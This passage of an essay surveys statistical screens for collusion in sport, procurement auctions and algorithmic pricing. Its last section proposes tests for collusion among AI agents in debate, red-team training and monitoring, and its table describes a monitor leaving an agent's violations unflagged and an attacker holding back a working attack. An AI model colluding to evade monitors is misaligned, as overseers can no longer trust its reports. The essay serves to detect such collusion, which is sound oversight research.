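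A careful fixer might keep his bets too small to move the spread. Bernhardt and Heston therefore looked at games between lesser teams, which attracted so little betting that Las Vegas bookmakers didn't set a spread. They instead forecast each margin from Sagarin ratings, a published measure of team strength, and adjusted for home advantage. Favourites again won by a little less than the forecast more often than by a little more.

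This is strong but imperfect evidence against Wolfers's reading. A local bookmaker might still take bets on such games. Also, if the ratings exaggerated the difference between strong and weak teams, favourites would fall short of the forecast for that reason alone.

Other economists used professional sport as the comparison. Richard Borghesi found the same pattern in the National Basketball Association (NBA) and in professional American football, and argued that highly paid players wouldn't risk their careers for a bribe. Jonathan Gibbs of Stanford found that big NBA favourites won without covering the point spread 40.9% of the time, compared with a forecast of 37.7%, as reported in The New York Sun's *Blowouts Likely Target Of Point-Shaving*. Gibbs thought that some professionals might shave points, since fringe and ageing players have less future income to lose. But those players also have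 less influence on the score.

Diemer and Leeds (2022), in *The Point Spread as a Reference Point*, used 26,739 NBA games from 1993 to 2019 to confirm that strong favourites fall short of the point spread too often. The professional leagues are a weaker comparison than college games without a spread. High pay makes a bribe less tempting, but people still bet plenty on the games, and prosecutors have since brought cases over fixing in the NBA too.

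### How honest teams produce the pattern

A team that is ahead late in a game should try to prevent a comeback, even if it scores fewer points as a result. Suppose it expects to win by 6 points, and the final margin typically differs from that by about 6 points (the standard deviation). If the margins follow a bell curve, the team has about an 84% chance of winning. Holding the ball leaves both teams fewer chances to score. If this lowers the expected margin to 5 and the standard deviation to 4, the chance of winning rises to about 89%. The trailing team has the opposite incentive, so it shoots early and fouls on purpose to get the ball back sooner.

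*Do Basketball Scoring Patterns Reflect Illegal Point Shaving or Optimal In-Game Adjustments?* (Gregory, 2017) models how teams would best adjust their play during a game. After the first five seconds of a possession, the team with the ball gets one chance to shoot every second until the 35-second limit. It shoots if the points it can expect from that chance are worth more than waiting for a better one, given the score and the time left. The defending team can choose to foul. Teams get a reward for winning, regardless of the margin.

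Gregory estimated each side's shooting and turnover rates from the first halves of 5,258 real games, then simulated the second halves. Point shavers would probably adjust the score late in a game, so using first-half data reduced the risk of counting their cheating as normal play. Gregory also started each simulation from a half-time lead drawn from a symmetric distribution, so any lopsidedness had to come from the second half.

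When the simulated teams tried only to score as many points as possible in each possession, the final margins were nearly symmetric. When they slowed down or sped up to improve their chances of winning, wins by less than the typical margin became more common than wins by more. Once Gregory added deliberate fouls, the shares in the two ranges almost matched those in real games. He then applied Wolfers's test to these games. Although the simulation contained no bribes, the test indicated point shaving in about 7% of games with spreads above 16 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from the result for real games.

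The lopsidedness arises because a team gives up fewer points by stalling than by hurrying. The leading team therefore changes its play more than the trailing team, and big leads tend to shrink or grow more slowly. Real teams behave in much the same way. In the last five minutes, a ten-point difference in score changed the length of possessions by more than two seconds on average. Quick fouls were about four times as common when fouling was the best choice under the model as when it wasn't.

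Diemer and Leeds object that bettors should anticipate such tactics, which would lower the spread. But the spread is a single number, so it can match the average margin even when the distribution of margins is skewed. In the sample used by Berkowitz and colleagues, the average margin for strong favourites almost exactly matched the spread, but the median result was half a point below it because a few very large wins offset many small shortfalls.

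Gregory's simulation shows that honest play can account for the gap that Wolfers found, so the gap is not evidence of point shaving. Some shaving could still be going on, at a level too low for this test to detect.

### What later tests left unexplained

Berkowitz and colleagues repeated Wolfers's comparison on 21,190 games from 2007–08 to 2012–13 and found almost the same gap, 44.8% against 39.3%. Part of the gap comes from the rules, because basketball games can't end in a tie and a favourite that needs overtime usually wins by only a few points. Strong favourites won 69 of their 100 overtime games, every time by less than the spread. Leaving out overtime games reduced the gap from 5.5 percentage points to 4.1.

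They also avoided assuming symmetry by using bets on who will win regardless of the margin. If a favourite has a 93% chance of winning and a 50% chance of covering the spread, it should win without covering 43% of the time. After a correction for a known bias in such odds, strong favourites were expected to win without covering in 43.2% of games. They did so in 44.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. However, this method can only detect shaving that bettors don't expect. If bettors had already allowed for it, the spread would be lower and the expected share would include the shaved games. Berkowitz and colleagues also checked whether the same teams kept falling short in the same or neighbouring seasons, as teams with corrupt players might, and found no evidence of this.

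Some later results did look like fixing. In *Failing to Cover* (2013), Diemer and Leeds found two peaks in the results, one on each side of the spread. This would fit favourites who win by too little and underdogs who lose by too much. The pattern disappeared in the NCAA tournament, the closely watched national championship. Rigging in sumo also seemed to fade under scrutiny, but players have more reason to try to win in a championship, which could also explain the change. By 2022, having seen a similar pattern in the NBA, Diemer and Leeds preferred an innocent explanation, that an underdog that can no longer win may treat the spread as a target and take risks to beat it, which can lead to either a narrow loss or a heavy one. They left this explanation for others to test.

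Other evidence doesn't depend on scores. *Point-Shaving and Policy Failure* reports that 2.1% of top-division college players in a 2012 survey said someone had asked them to influence a game, while investigators had been catching about one team per decade. The players who were asked may not have agreed, but the figures suggest that some fixing goes undetected.

### The prosecutions of 2025 and 2026

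Federal prosecutors have since alleged that fixing in college basketball involved many teams. FBI arrests in October 2025 drew attention mostly to the NBA, but the investigation reportedly covered college games too. In January 2026, prosecutors in Philadelphia charged 20 players and six alleged fixers. The US Attorney described a three-year scheme that involved 17 college teams and 29 games, according to Billy Penn (2026), a local news site. The fixers allegedly paid players hundreds of thousands of dollars in bribes and bet millions.

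Convictions followed. The gambler Shane Hennen pleaded guilty in October to charges that included bribery in sporting contests (Field Level Media, *Vegas bettor pleads guilty to game-fixing, point-shaving schemes*, 2026). Another fixer, Jalen Smith, was sentenced to six years in prison and ordered to repay about $1.1 million (Rybaltowski, *Fixer in college hoops scandal receives six years in prison*, 2026). In November, the former New Orleans player Dyquavion Short was sentenced to one day in prison and two years of supervised release (Tupikova, *Dyquavion Short Sentenced in NCAA Point-Shaving Case*, 2026).

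These cases don't confirm Wolfers's estimate. The dataset that Berkowitz and colleagues used covers about 3,700 games a season, so a rate of 1% would mean around 110 fixed games in three years. The Philadelphia case involved far fewer, 29, but those are only the games that one investigation could link to one group of fixers. The true number could be well above or below 110.

The fixers also used a method that Wolfers's test wasn't designed to detect. Rybaltowski writes that they sometimes recruited players on teams facing the prominent coaches Rick Pitino and Dusty May. Those teams were probably underdogs, and an underdog fails to cover by losing by more than the spread. In a game with a strong favourite, this moves the margin into the upper range, so it would make Wolfers's gap smaller. After the 2025 arrests, Heston stood by his conclusion that individual incidents do not reflect widespread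 corruption, according to the University of Maryland's Robert H. Smith School of Business' *Past Study on Point Shaving Gives Context to FBI Gambling Probe* (2025). His study undermined the evidence for widespread fixing, but it couldn't show how much fixing there was, especially by underdogs.

### Monitoring the bets

Fixers who want to profit have to place bets, and these may reveal the fix even when the score doesn't. Rodney Paul and Andrew Weinbach looked for unusually frequent betting against strong college favourites and found none. Diemer pointed out that they had counted bets rather than money. If only a few people know about a fix, the sign is more likely to be a few large bets than many small ones.

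Commercial alert systems monitor betting odds. Sportradar, a sports data company, compares bookmakers' odds during a match with those from a forecasting model. David Forrest and Ian McHale describe this approach in *Using Statistics to Detect Match Fixing in Sport* (2019), with examples from football and tennis. If the two sets of odds diverge, analysts look for an innocent reason, such as an injury, before judging how likely a fix is. Sports authorities use the resulting reports in disciplinary cases, and the Court of Arbitration for Sport has accepted them as evidence.

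The accuracy of such a system is hard to measure because nobody has a full list of fixed matches. An alert that leads to no conviction may be a false alarm or a fix that nobody could prove. Matches without an alert receive less scrutiny, so missed fixes tend to stay unknown. Convictions are also an imperfect check if the alert was part of the evidence. Most alerts may be false because fixing is rare, as in the coin-flip example.

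### Eighteen moves to light squares

Wolfers at least started from a pattern that fixing would produce. Bobby Fischer, who had accused the Soviets of collusion at Curaçao, later made a much weaker case against Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov. He claimed they had prearranged every game of their 1985 world championship match, move by move. His only concrete evidence came from the fourth game, in which White, starting on move 21, moved to a light square 18 times in a row. Half the squares on a chessboard are light, so if each move were like a coin flip, a run at least this long would occur in about one in 11,000 games of that length.

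Segal (2007), in *Chess, Chance and Conspiracy*, showed why this figure is misleading. Karpov and Kasparov played 144 games across their five championship matches, and a run in any of them might have drawn attention. Counting all 144 games raises the probability to about 1.3%. The coin-flip assumption is also wrong, because the available moves depend on which pieces are left and where they stand. When the run began, 33 of White's 43 legal moves led to light squares. Segal recalculated the probability using the share of legal moves that led to light squares at each turn and got 0.65% for this one game, more than 70 times the coin-flip figure. If the other games had offered similar chances, at least one of the 144 would probably have contained a run like this.

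Segal then used a chess program to rate White's moves and found no significant difference in quality between the run and the rest of the game. In a large database, he found 11 long games between strong players with similar material on the board. Four had longer runs, including one of 46 moves. Fischer had made 13 consecutive moves to dark squares against Samuel Reshevsky in 1957. By Segal's method, that run had a probability of 0.23%, so it was less likely than the run Fischer found incredible.

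Prearrangement also gives players no reason to prefer light squares. The Soviet draws at Curaçao were more suspicious because the players had something to gain from them.

### Two requirements for a screen

A screen for collusion needs a comparison group of contestants who have nothing to gain from colluding but are otherwise in much the same situation. College games without a betting spread came close to this. If a suspicious pattern also appears in the comparison group, it isn't a reliable sign of collusion, even if investigators can't yet explain it.

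The second requirement is an explicit model of honest play, because a comparison group can show that a baseline is wrong without showing what the right one is for the contests under suspicion. The model has to reflect what contestants are trying to achieve. Gregory notes that if teams cared about their margin as well as winning, results would be less lopsided than his model predicts. Investigators should also fit the model to behaviour that colluders had little reason to distort, as Gregory did with the first halves of games.

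Overseers of AI agents can create comparison groups on purpose, which economists who study sport usually can't. But they first need to know what the agents would gain from colluding. A bribed basketball player gains money, but it may be much harder to tell what two AI debaters would gain, so a contest that seems to give them no reason to collude may still give them one.

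## Evidence from bid rigging and price fixing

Firms that rig bids do it to raise the price, whereas an AI debater's reasons for colluding may be hard to identify. Governments spend about 12% of national income on public procurement, according to *Collusion in Public Procurement* (Chassang and Kawai, 2025). They often publish every bid, so investigators can study the losing bids as well as the winning ones. Investigators can also start from the modest assumption that an honest firm doesn't repeatedly pass up money it could have earned by bidding slightly differently.

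### How a bidding ring works

Suppose a town wants a road repaired and will pay at most $100,000, which is called the reserve price. Three firms submit sealed bids, and the lowest bidder gets the job at the price it bid. The work would cost firm A $80,000, firm B $85,000 and firm C $90,000. If they compete, each adds a margin to its cost, and they might bid $88,000, $91,000 and $95,000. Firm A wins and makes $8,000.

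If the three firms form a ring, they choose the winner beforehand. Firm A bids $97,000, while B and C submit cover bids of $99,000 and $100,000 that are meant to lose. The town sees three bids and a price under its limit, but it pays $9,000 more than it would have if the firms had competed, and A makes a profit of $17,000. Firm A can compensate the others in cash or by losing to them later, much as sumo wrestlers returned favours.

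Firm B could cheat by bidding $96,000, which would earn it $11,000. Rings discourage this by threatening a price war, and published bids help by letting everyone see who cheated. Chassang and Kawai describe two common ways of sharing the work. In bid rotation, members take turns winning. In an incumbency scheme, each firm keeps the customers it already has.

### Losing bids that ignore costs

A cover bid only has to be high, so it needn't reflect what the job would cost the firm. Robert Porter and Douglas Zona used this idea in a 1993 study of state highway contracts. Among firms outside the suspected ring, those with lower costs tended to bid lower, in both winning and losing bids. Among the suspected members, the order of the losing bids did not follow costs. Investigators need to know roughly who is in the ring and have honest outsiders for comparison, so the method can't be used on a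 ring that includes nearly everyone.

In 2003, Patrick Bajari and Lixin Ye proposed testing for two properties that honest bids should have. Let *b*ᵢ be firm *i*'s bid, let *z*ᵢ be its known cost factors, such as distance from the site and current workload, and let *z* be the full list (*z*₁, …, *z*ₙ).

Conditional independence means that bids are unrelated once these cost factors are accounted for:

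P(*b*₁ ≤ *x*₁, …, *b*ₙ ≤ *x*ₙ | *z*) = P(*b*₁ ≤ *x*₁ | *z*) × … × P(*b*ₙ ≤ *x*ₙ | *z*)

An investigator can predict each firm's bid from *z* and compare the prediction with the real bid. If firms A and B bid higher than predicted in the same auctions and lower than predicted in the same auctions, they may be coordinating.

Exchangeability means that a rival's identity should not matter beyond its costs. If *F* is the joint distribution of the bids, then for every reordering *π* of the firms:

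*F*(*b*₁, …, *b*ₙ | *z*₁, …, *z*ₙ) = *F*(*b*π₍₁₎, …, *b*π₍ₙ₎ | *z*π₍₁₎, …, *z*π₍ₙ₎)

Firm A should react to B's distance from the site exactly as it reacts to C's. If A bids lower when C is nearby but ignores B's distance, it may be competing with C and not with B.

Both tests can raise false alarms when firms know something that the investigator doesn't. If every firm visits the site and finds rock under the road, they will all bid high, and their bids will move together without any collusion. A ring can also pass both tests if every member works out its honest bid and adds 20%, because the bids will still be independent and exchangeable.

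### Near-tied bids

Japan's national government used to keep the reserve price for construction work secret. If every bid was above it, officials announced the lowest bid and the firms bid again. *Detecting Large-Scale Collusion in Procurement Auctions* (Kawai and Nakabayashi, 2022) used these second rounds to look for collusion. The lowest bidder in the first round may well have the lowest costs, so an honest firm could often bid lowest in both rounds. But when the two lowest first-round bids nearly tie, neither firm has shown much of an advantage, and each should have about an even chance of bidding lower in the second round.

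In data from 2003 to 2005, the lowest bidder stayed lowest more than 95% of the time, even after a near tie, while the second and third bidders swapped places about half the time. A bidding ring would produce this pattern because it cares who wins but not which loser comes second. Since the second and third bidders come from the same auctions, it is hard to attribute the pattern to unusual features of the work or the rules. If firms were honest and the lowest bidder had even odds of staying lowest after a near tie, it would do so in at least 19 of 20 auctions only about once in every 50,000 sets of 20.

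Kawai and Nakabayashi studied about 42,000 auctions worth some $40 billion and identified more than 1,000 firms whose conduct was inconsistent with competition. Those firms had won about 15,000 projects, or 37% of the total.

Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues (2022), in *Using Bid Rotation and Incumbency to Detect Collusion*, applied the same idea to the two ways of sharing work, taking turns to win and leaving contracts with the incumbent. Both patterns can arise without collusion. A firm that has just won several contracts may be short of staff and bid high on the next one, and a firm that already serves a customer may have lower costs. But if the two lowest bids nearly tie, luck should decide which of two honest firms wins. Firms that narrowly win should then be incumbents about as often as firms that narrowly lose, and should have won about as much work recently.

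A known cartel provided a check on this method. During most of the 1980s, dairies around Cincinnati, Ohio, colluded on contracts to supply milk to schools, agreeing that each district's current supplier would keep its contract. In that area, about 80% of narrow winners were incumbents, compared with about 20% of narrow losers. In the rest of Ohio, the figures were about 50% and 43%. The test therefore flagged the auctions with known collusion but did not reject honest competition in the comparison group. Wolfers's basketball test failed to make this distinction.

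In Japanese municipal contracts that recur, such as maintenance work, narrow winners were also much more likely than narrow losers to be incumbents, though these contracts made up less than 5% of the sample. For public works more generally, Kawai and colleagues compared each firm's wins over the previous 90 days with what was normal for that firm. By this measure, narrow winners had recently won less work than narrow losers, as they would if firms were taking turns.

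### Missing close bids

Near ties were themselves surprisingly rare between winners and losers. Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Screens for Non-Competitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions*, examined 7,111 auctions held by Japanese municipalities from 2004 to 2018 and 78,272 held by a national ministry from 2001 to 2006. For each bid, they calculated:

Δ = (own bid − lowest rival bid) / reserve price

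Δ is negative if the firm won and positive if it lost. In both sets of auctions, the distribution of Δ had a gap around zero. Bids were generally close together. In the municipal auctions, half of the losing bids exceeded the winning bid by at most 2% of the reserve price, but very few were just above the winning bid.

The gap is suspicious because it means that winners could have asked for more money with little risk of losing. Suppose a firm's cost is *c* and its chance of winning with a bid of *b* is *D*(*b*). Its expected profit is (*b* − *c*)*D*(*b*). If *b* is its best bid, then raising it to a higher bid *b*′ can't increase that profit:

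(*b* − *c*)*D*(*b*) ≥ (*b*′ − *c*)*D*(*b*′)

This rearranges to:

*bD*(*b*) − *b*′*D*(*b*′) ≥ *c*[*D*(*b*) − *D*(*b*′)]

The right-hand side can't be negative, because costs are at least zero and a higher bid never improves the chance of winning. So *bD*(*b*) must be at least *b*′*D*(*b*′). If a firm wins 20% of the time, for example, raising its bids by 1% should reduce that to 19.8% or less. If there are no close rival bids, the firm would still have won 20% of the time with the higher bids, and would have earned more.

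The investigator doesn't need to know the firm's costs or what the firm knew about its rivals. The inequality also holds on average over many auctions, even if costs change from one to the next. But the investigator must choose the auctions using only information the firm had when it bid. If the investigator looked only at auctions the firm won, the firm's bids would seem too cautious, because it didn't know beforehand that it would win.

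Chassang and colleagues illustrated the method with 2007 to 2009 auctions in the city of Tsuchiura, where earlier research had found evidence of collusion. Firms there could have raised their bids by 0.08% and won almost as often. From this alone, the researchers calculated with 95% confidence that at most 87% of the bids were competitive.

Firms could also have gained by bidding lower. Cutting a bid by 2% would have raised the chance of winning from 22.6% to 66.2%. For a firm whose costs were 95% of its bid, average profit per auction would have risen from about 1.1% to 2.0% of the original bid. A firm could argue that its costs were too high for a lower bid to be profitable. But when the margin is thin, even a tiny price increase adds a lot to profit, so high costs make it harder to explain why the firm didn't raise its bid. If firms earned a markup of at least 2.5% over cost, the two tests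 together implied that at most 40% of the bids were competitive.

Several other findings link the gap to collusion. The gap was much smaller among bids below 80% of the reserve price than among bids above 90%, as expected if collusion keeps prices high. Japan's Fair Trade Commission had investigated four rings whose auctions were in the national data. After the investigations began, the gap disappeared among makers of traffic signs, bridges and floodgates, but it remained among suppliers of pre-stressed concrete, who had at first denied the charges and seem to have continued colluding for some time.

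Chassang and colleagues also ruled out two innocent explanations. If rounding bids had caused the gap, the gap should have appeared at all price levels, but it didn't. Renegotiation didn't explain the gap either, since it also appeared in contracts whose price never changed after the auction.

The test has less power when investigators pool many honest and rigged auctions. Across the full municipal and national datasets, honest bids partly filled the gap near the winning price, so checking whether bidders could have raised their bids revealed very few non-competitive bids, although the gap was still easy to see on a graph.

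### Safe tests

*Screening Adaptive Cartels* (Ortner, Chassang and colleagues, 2022) calls a test asymptotically safe if an honest firm passes with probability at least 1 − *G*(*M*), where *M* is the number of auctions tested and *G*(*M*) shrinks to zero as *M* grows. This must hold in every environment the regulator considers possible, even if the firm's rivals are colluding. The false-positive rate of such a test therefore approaches zero even if the regulator doesn't know exactly what the honest baseline is.

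The missing-bids test meets this definition because an honest firm has no reason to violate the inequality and should fail only if luck makes its observed win rate misleading. Chassang and colleagues calculate that, for 50,000 bids in auctions with no more than ten bidders each, there is a less than 0.4% chance that the observed win rate differs by more than 5 percentage points from what firms expected on average. The 0.4% limit is deliberately cautious, and they use tighter ones in their own analysis.

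Wolfers's basketball test isn't safe in this sense, since honest teams fail it more and more reliably as the number of games grows.

An unsafe test can help a cartel. Ortner and colleagues give the example of a regulator who investigates every firm in an industry whenever the winning price changes abruptly. Suppose a cartel would normally collapse because each firm would rather undercut the others today than share high profits later. Undercutting sets off a price war, and the sudden fall in price now triggers an investigation of every firm, including the one that cheated. If the penalty is large enough, no firm cheats, and the regulator's test keeps the cartel together. A safe test applied to each firm separately avoids this because a firm can protect itself by competing, whatever the others do.

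Some safe tests look for losing bids very close to the winning bid, the opposite of the missing-bids pattern. In theory, a ring whose members know one another's costs does best if the cover bids are just above the winning bid. Honest firms wouldn't keep submitting nearly tied bids, because any of the losers could win by bidding slightly less. If prices were already too low for that to be profitable, the likely losers wouldn't spend money on preparing a bid. Regulators look for bids that are unusually close together, and Ortner and colleagues suggest that some Japanese rings may have left a gap between the winning and losing bids to avoid attention.

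How safe a test is depends on what the regulator is willing to assume. The missing-bids test assumes that winning one contract doesn't affect a firm's costs on the next, but a firm that expects to learn from a job might reasonably bid below cost to get it. The test also assumes that firms have a realistic idea of their chances. Even if both assumptions hold, failing the test shows only that a firm wasn't bidding in its own short-term interest, which could be because of collusion or poor judgement.

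### How pricing software can reach high prices

Pricing software can keep prices high without any messages, as in the simulations and the German petrol stations mentioned earlier. Much of the early evidence comes from Q-learning, a simple way for a program to learn by trial and error. The program keeps a score for each price it can charge. It usually picks the price with the highest score and occasionally tries another at random. After each round, it updates the score of the price it charged:

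new score = (1 − *α*) × old score + *α* × (profit + *γ* × best current score)

Here *α* sets how quickly the program learns, and *γ* sets how much it values future profit.

Calvano and colleagues (2020), who ran those simulations, let each program base its price on what both had charged in the previous round, so it could learn to answer a price cut with one of its own. Once both programs behave this way, neither gains much by undercutting the other. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) reviews the debate that followed. Some economists argued that prices were high because the programs had not explored enough alternatives. Others argued that the simulations did not show the programs systematically learning collusive strategies.

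Software can also reach high prices without being able to punish a rival. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) simulated two Q-learning sellers whose only memory of earlier prices was a score for each price they could charge. The sellers had costs of 0.10 and 0.20 per unit and could charge any price from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. After a million rounds, they had usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, which earned both of them more than the most profitable competitive equilibrium, 0.50 and 0.55. Each tried a random price only 1% of the time, so its scores for other prices could be badly out of date. The high prices came from these errors, which happened to benefit both sellers.

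In 2024, Sara Fish and colleagues reported that pricing agents built on large language models could also reach high prices without communicating. Such an agent may have already learned from its training text that undercutting a rival can start a price war, instead of needing a million rounds to learn it. If it is told to maximise long-term profit and can see past prices, it may keep its own price high to avoid a price war, as an experienced manager would. Other experiments have let agents in simulated markets send messages.

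### Auditing one seller's prices

Because there may be no messages to find, Hartline and colleagues propose auditing each seller's prices by measuring its regret. Regret is how much more the seller could have earned by charging different prices while everyone else behaved as they did. If *x*ₜ(*p*) is the amount that the seller would have sold in round *t* at price *p*, its profit would have been *u*ₜ(*p*) = (*p* − *c*)*x*ₜ(*p*). Its average regret over *T* rounds is:

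*R* = max over *σ* of (1/*T*) Σₜ [*u*ₜ(*σ*(*p*ₜ)) − *u*ₜ(*p*ₜ)]

The function *σ* is a rule for replacing prices, such as "charge 0.50 whenever you charged 0.60". A seller that competes well should have regret close to zero, because it has found the best response to its rivals. A seller in a cartel will have higher regret, because it could earn more in the short run by undercutting the others. The missing-bids test relies on the same principle.

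In the simulated market, if the first seller charges 0.60 and its rival charges 0.65, the first seller sells to about 34% of buyers and earns an average of 0.169 per buyer. At 0.50, it would have sold to about 44% and earned 0.176. Its regret is about 0.006 per buyer, or nearly 4% of its profit.

An audit that only compares a seller's earnings with what the best single price would have earned can miss collusion. Hartline and colleagues describe a seller that can tell which buyers won't pay much. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. No single price would have earned more, so the seller appears to be competing. But it could have earned more by replacing 0.66 with 0.60 and keeping the 0.30 price. An audit that checks every rule for replacing the seller's prices with others would detect this.

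The auditor can see how much a seller sold at the price it charged, but not how much it would have sold at others. The 2024 method therefore requires the seller to try every price occasionally and to record the probability of each choice. It gives rarer prices more weight, so each sale at a price charged 5% of the time counts 20 times. The 2025 version also works for sellers who never use some prices. It makes the worst-case assumption that the seller would have sold as much at an untried price as at the next lower price it used. The seller must therefore collect enough data to show that it is competing.

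Both versions require a great deal of data. Let *k* be the number of possible prices, *p*ₘₐₓ the highest of them, *π* the lowest probability with which the seller charges any price it uses, and *α* the acceptable chance of error. The audit passes sellers with regret up to *r* and fails those with regret of at least 2*r*, each with probability at least 1 − *α*, if the number of rounds satisfies:

*T* ≥ 2 ln(2*k*²/*α*) × (*k p*ₘₐₓ/*r*)² × (1/*π* + 1)²

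For example, if a seller has ten possible prices of up to $1 and charges each at least 1% of the time, the formula gives about 6.8 billion rounds to separate regret of 5 cents from regret of 10 cents with 95% confidence. This is a worst-case guarantee, and fewer rounds may be enough in practice. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement is large and say the method is best suited to online markets with very frequent sales.

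A seller can also pass if the auditor doesn't know its costs. The simulated seller's true cost was 0.10, but if it had been 0.30, 0.60 would have been its best price against a rival charging 0.65. The audit uses whichever plausible cost makes a seller's regret lowest. In the simulation, it estimated regret of about 0.012 at the true cost and 0.003 at a cost of 0.30. With a pass mark of 0.006, the seller would fail if the auditor knew its cost and pass if the auditor thought 0.30 was possible. Conversely, a seller with badly designed software may fail without having colluded.

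### What a screen can do in court

In the United States, a firm doesn't break the law just by keeping its prices high because it expects its rivals to do the same. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements and conspiracies to restrain trade. Chassang and Ortner (2022) explain in *Regulating Collusion* that courts have come to expect evidence of communication, although the statute doesn't explicitly require it. One reason is that a remedy is hard to find, because a judge can't sensibly order a firm to set prices without considering how its competitors will react. When the US Justice Department sued the rental software company RealPage in 2024, it alleged that landlords had used the software to share confidential information, which would be the kind of communication courts expect.

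A screen can show that prices or bids are hard to reconcile with competition, but it can't show that anyone made an agreement. The probability of guilt after a flag may also be too low to meet the legal standard of proof. Chassang and Ortner suggest that the civil standard corresponds to odds of at least 1 to 1 that the defendant is guilty, though antitrust cases in practice require odds closer to 2 to 1. For a criminal conviction, the odds should be roughly 10 to 1 or better. In the earlier coin example, about 6 of the 50 flagged pairs were guilty, so the odds of guilt after a flag were about 1 to 7.

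Even getting a US court to hear the case has become harder. Plaintiffs used to rely on suspicious pricing to persuade a judge to open discovery, the stage at which they can demand a firm's internal documents. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled that plaintiffs must first offer plausible evidence of an agreement, and that similar conduct by several firms isn't enough. Ortner and colleagues argue that a failed safe test could meet this standard, because competition can't explain the result. Plaintiffs would still need the internal documents to win.

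Competition authorities mostly use screens to decide where to investigate. Brazil, South Korea, Switzerland and the United Kingdom all run them on procurement data. Some researchers have trained machine-learning models on bids from past cartel cases, and Idowu and colleagues cite evidence that a model trained in one country can work in another. A suspicious result can help an authority obtain a search warrant or negotiate a settlement in which a firm changes its conduct without admitting guilt. Statistical evidence has sometimes played a larger part in court, as in a case in Mexico.

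Firms can also learn from an investigation what to hide. Kawai and Nakabayashi found that after one intervention in Japan, the firms' bids looked more competitive, apparently because the firms were concealing their collusion. Authorities therefore also try to turn cartel members against one another through leniency programmes, under which the first firm to confess can escape punishment. A screen that makes discovery seem likely gives each member a reason to confess before the others do. In the United States, such confessions are prosecutors' main source of usable evidence against cartels.

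## Adapting the tests to debate, red-team training and AI monitors

Nobody appears to have run a sports-style test for collusion on AI debate, red-team training or AI monitors. The nearest published work, *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), applies statistics to a real incident of collusion between AI agents, but not in any of these three arrangements. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes most research on AI collusion as speculative or limited to simple settings. The tests proposed below are therefore untried, although researchers have measured several of the innocent explanations the tests would need to rule out.

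Online games offer a partial precedent, because opposing teams sometimes secretly cooperate. *Collusion Detection in Team-Based Multiplayer Games* (2022) uses how often the same two opponents meet, since colluders tend to arrange to play each other. It combines this with other features because none is enough alone. In AI oversight, the operator decides who meets whom, so frequent meetings don't indicate collusion. But the operator can also assign opponents and stakes at random.

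### What could take the place of the eighth win

A sumo wrestler with seven wins on the last day usually needs the next win far more than his opponent does, which gives the two a reason to make a deal. Operators set thresholds for AI agents too, although the agents have no rank or salary. A company might retrain a debater whose score falls below a pass mark, or release a defender once enough attacks on it fail. An agent might lose access to the company's systems after a fixed number of flags. Near such a threshold, one result can matter a lot to one side and very little to the other.

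A threshold only helps a test if the agents know about it and it affects what they do. Duggan and Levitt could estimate in dollars what a sumo wrestler's eighth win was worth, but nobody can do that for a model that faces retraining. If a test finds nothing, the agents may be honest, or the threshold may not matter to them.

| | Debate | Red-team training | AI monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest | Two debaters argue before a judge | An attacker tries to make a defender misbehave | A monitor reviews an agent's work |
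| High-stakes moment | One more loss would put the opponent below the pass mark | The defender is close to the pass mark for release | One more flag would cost the agent its access |
| Favour | Staying silent about the opponent's error | Holding back an attack that would work | Not flagging a violation |
| Signature | More silence with one partner, mainly when it is in need | A known weakness goes unused against one defender, mainly near the pass mark | More missed violations by one agent, mainly when it is one flag from the limit |
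| Innocent explanation | The debater finds this opponent's writing unusually convincing | The defender has learned to block this attacker's tricks, or the attacker refuses to write attacks | The monitor shares the agent's blind spots or is lenient toward familiar work |

In all three arrangements, an agent does its rival a favour by leaving something undone. An overseer can't count omissions without knowing what an honest rival would have done. Planted cases solve this problem because the overseer inserts the error or violation and so knows what there is to report.

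### Debate with planted errors

To test whether debater A goes easy on debater B, the overseer can prepare several hundred arguments and put one error in each, such as a misquoted source or a wrong sum. A then debates an opponent that presents one of these arguments. If A doesn't point out the error by the end of the debate, the overseer counts a miss.

A can miss an error without colluding, so the overseer first shows A each argument outside any debate and drops from the test any errors that A usually fails to find. Some of the arguments should contain no error, because otherwise a debater that objects to everything would look diligent.

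The overseer then varies two things at random. A's opponent is either B, the suspected partner, or a stranger, meaning a model with no history of working with A. The stakes for that opponent are either high, because a loss would put it below the pass mark, or low. A's own stakes stay low throughout, since a debater with a lot to lose might just try harder. If *m* is the miss rate, the partner-specific excess is:

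*E* = [*m*(partner, high) − *m*(partner, low)] − [*m*(stranger, high) − *m*(stranger, low)]

For example, A might miss 30% of B's errors when the stakes are high and 12% when they are low, compared with 14% and 10% of the stranger's. The excess is (30 − 12) − (14 − 10), or 14 percentage points. If A always finds B's style a little too convincing, both rates for B go up and the effect cancels out. A reluctance to criticise anyone who is about to fail also cancels out, because it raises the high-stakes rate for the stranger too. Economists call this a difference-in-differences comparison.

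The cancellation works only if the effects are additive. Suppose that high stakes double every miss rate because the extra instructions distract A. If A misses 10% of the stranger's errors and 20% of B's at low stakes, those rates rise to 20% and 40%. The excess is 10 points, although nobody has colluded. The overseer can reduce this risk by choosing errors that A misses equally often with both opponents at low stakes, so that doubling raises both rates equally.

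The excess can also miss real collusion. A debater that covered for B in every debate, whatever the stakes, would have an excess of zero. The overseer should therefore also report the plain difference between B and the stranger, even though similar training could explain that difference.

B might also argue better when it is in need, which parallels the effort objection from sumo. Comparing B with a stranger doesn't fully answer this objection, because B may respond to pressure more than the stranger does. The overseer can check by replacing A with other debaters. If they also miss more of B's errors when B is in need, B has probably become more persuasive. If only A misses more of them, favouritism is the more likely explanation.

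B repaying A's favour would be stronger evidence of collusion. In later debates, the overseer can put A close to the pass mark and see whether B now stays silent about A's errors. In a random half of these debates, the overseer first erases both agents' memory of earlier ones. If B spares A only when it can remember the favour, its silence looks like repayment rather than a general weakness in B.

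### Planted weaknesses and planted violations

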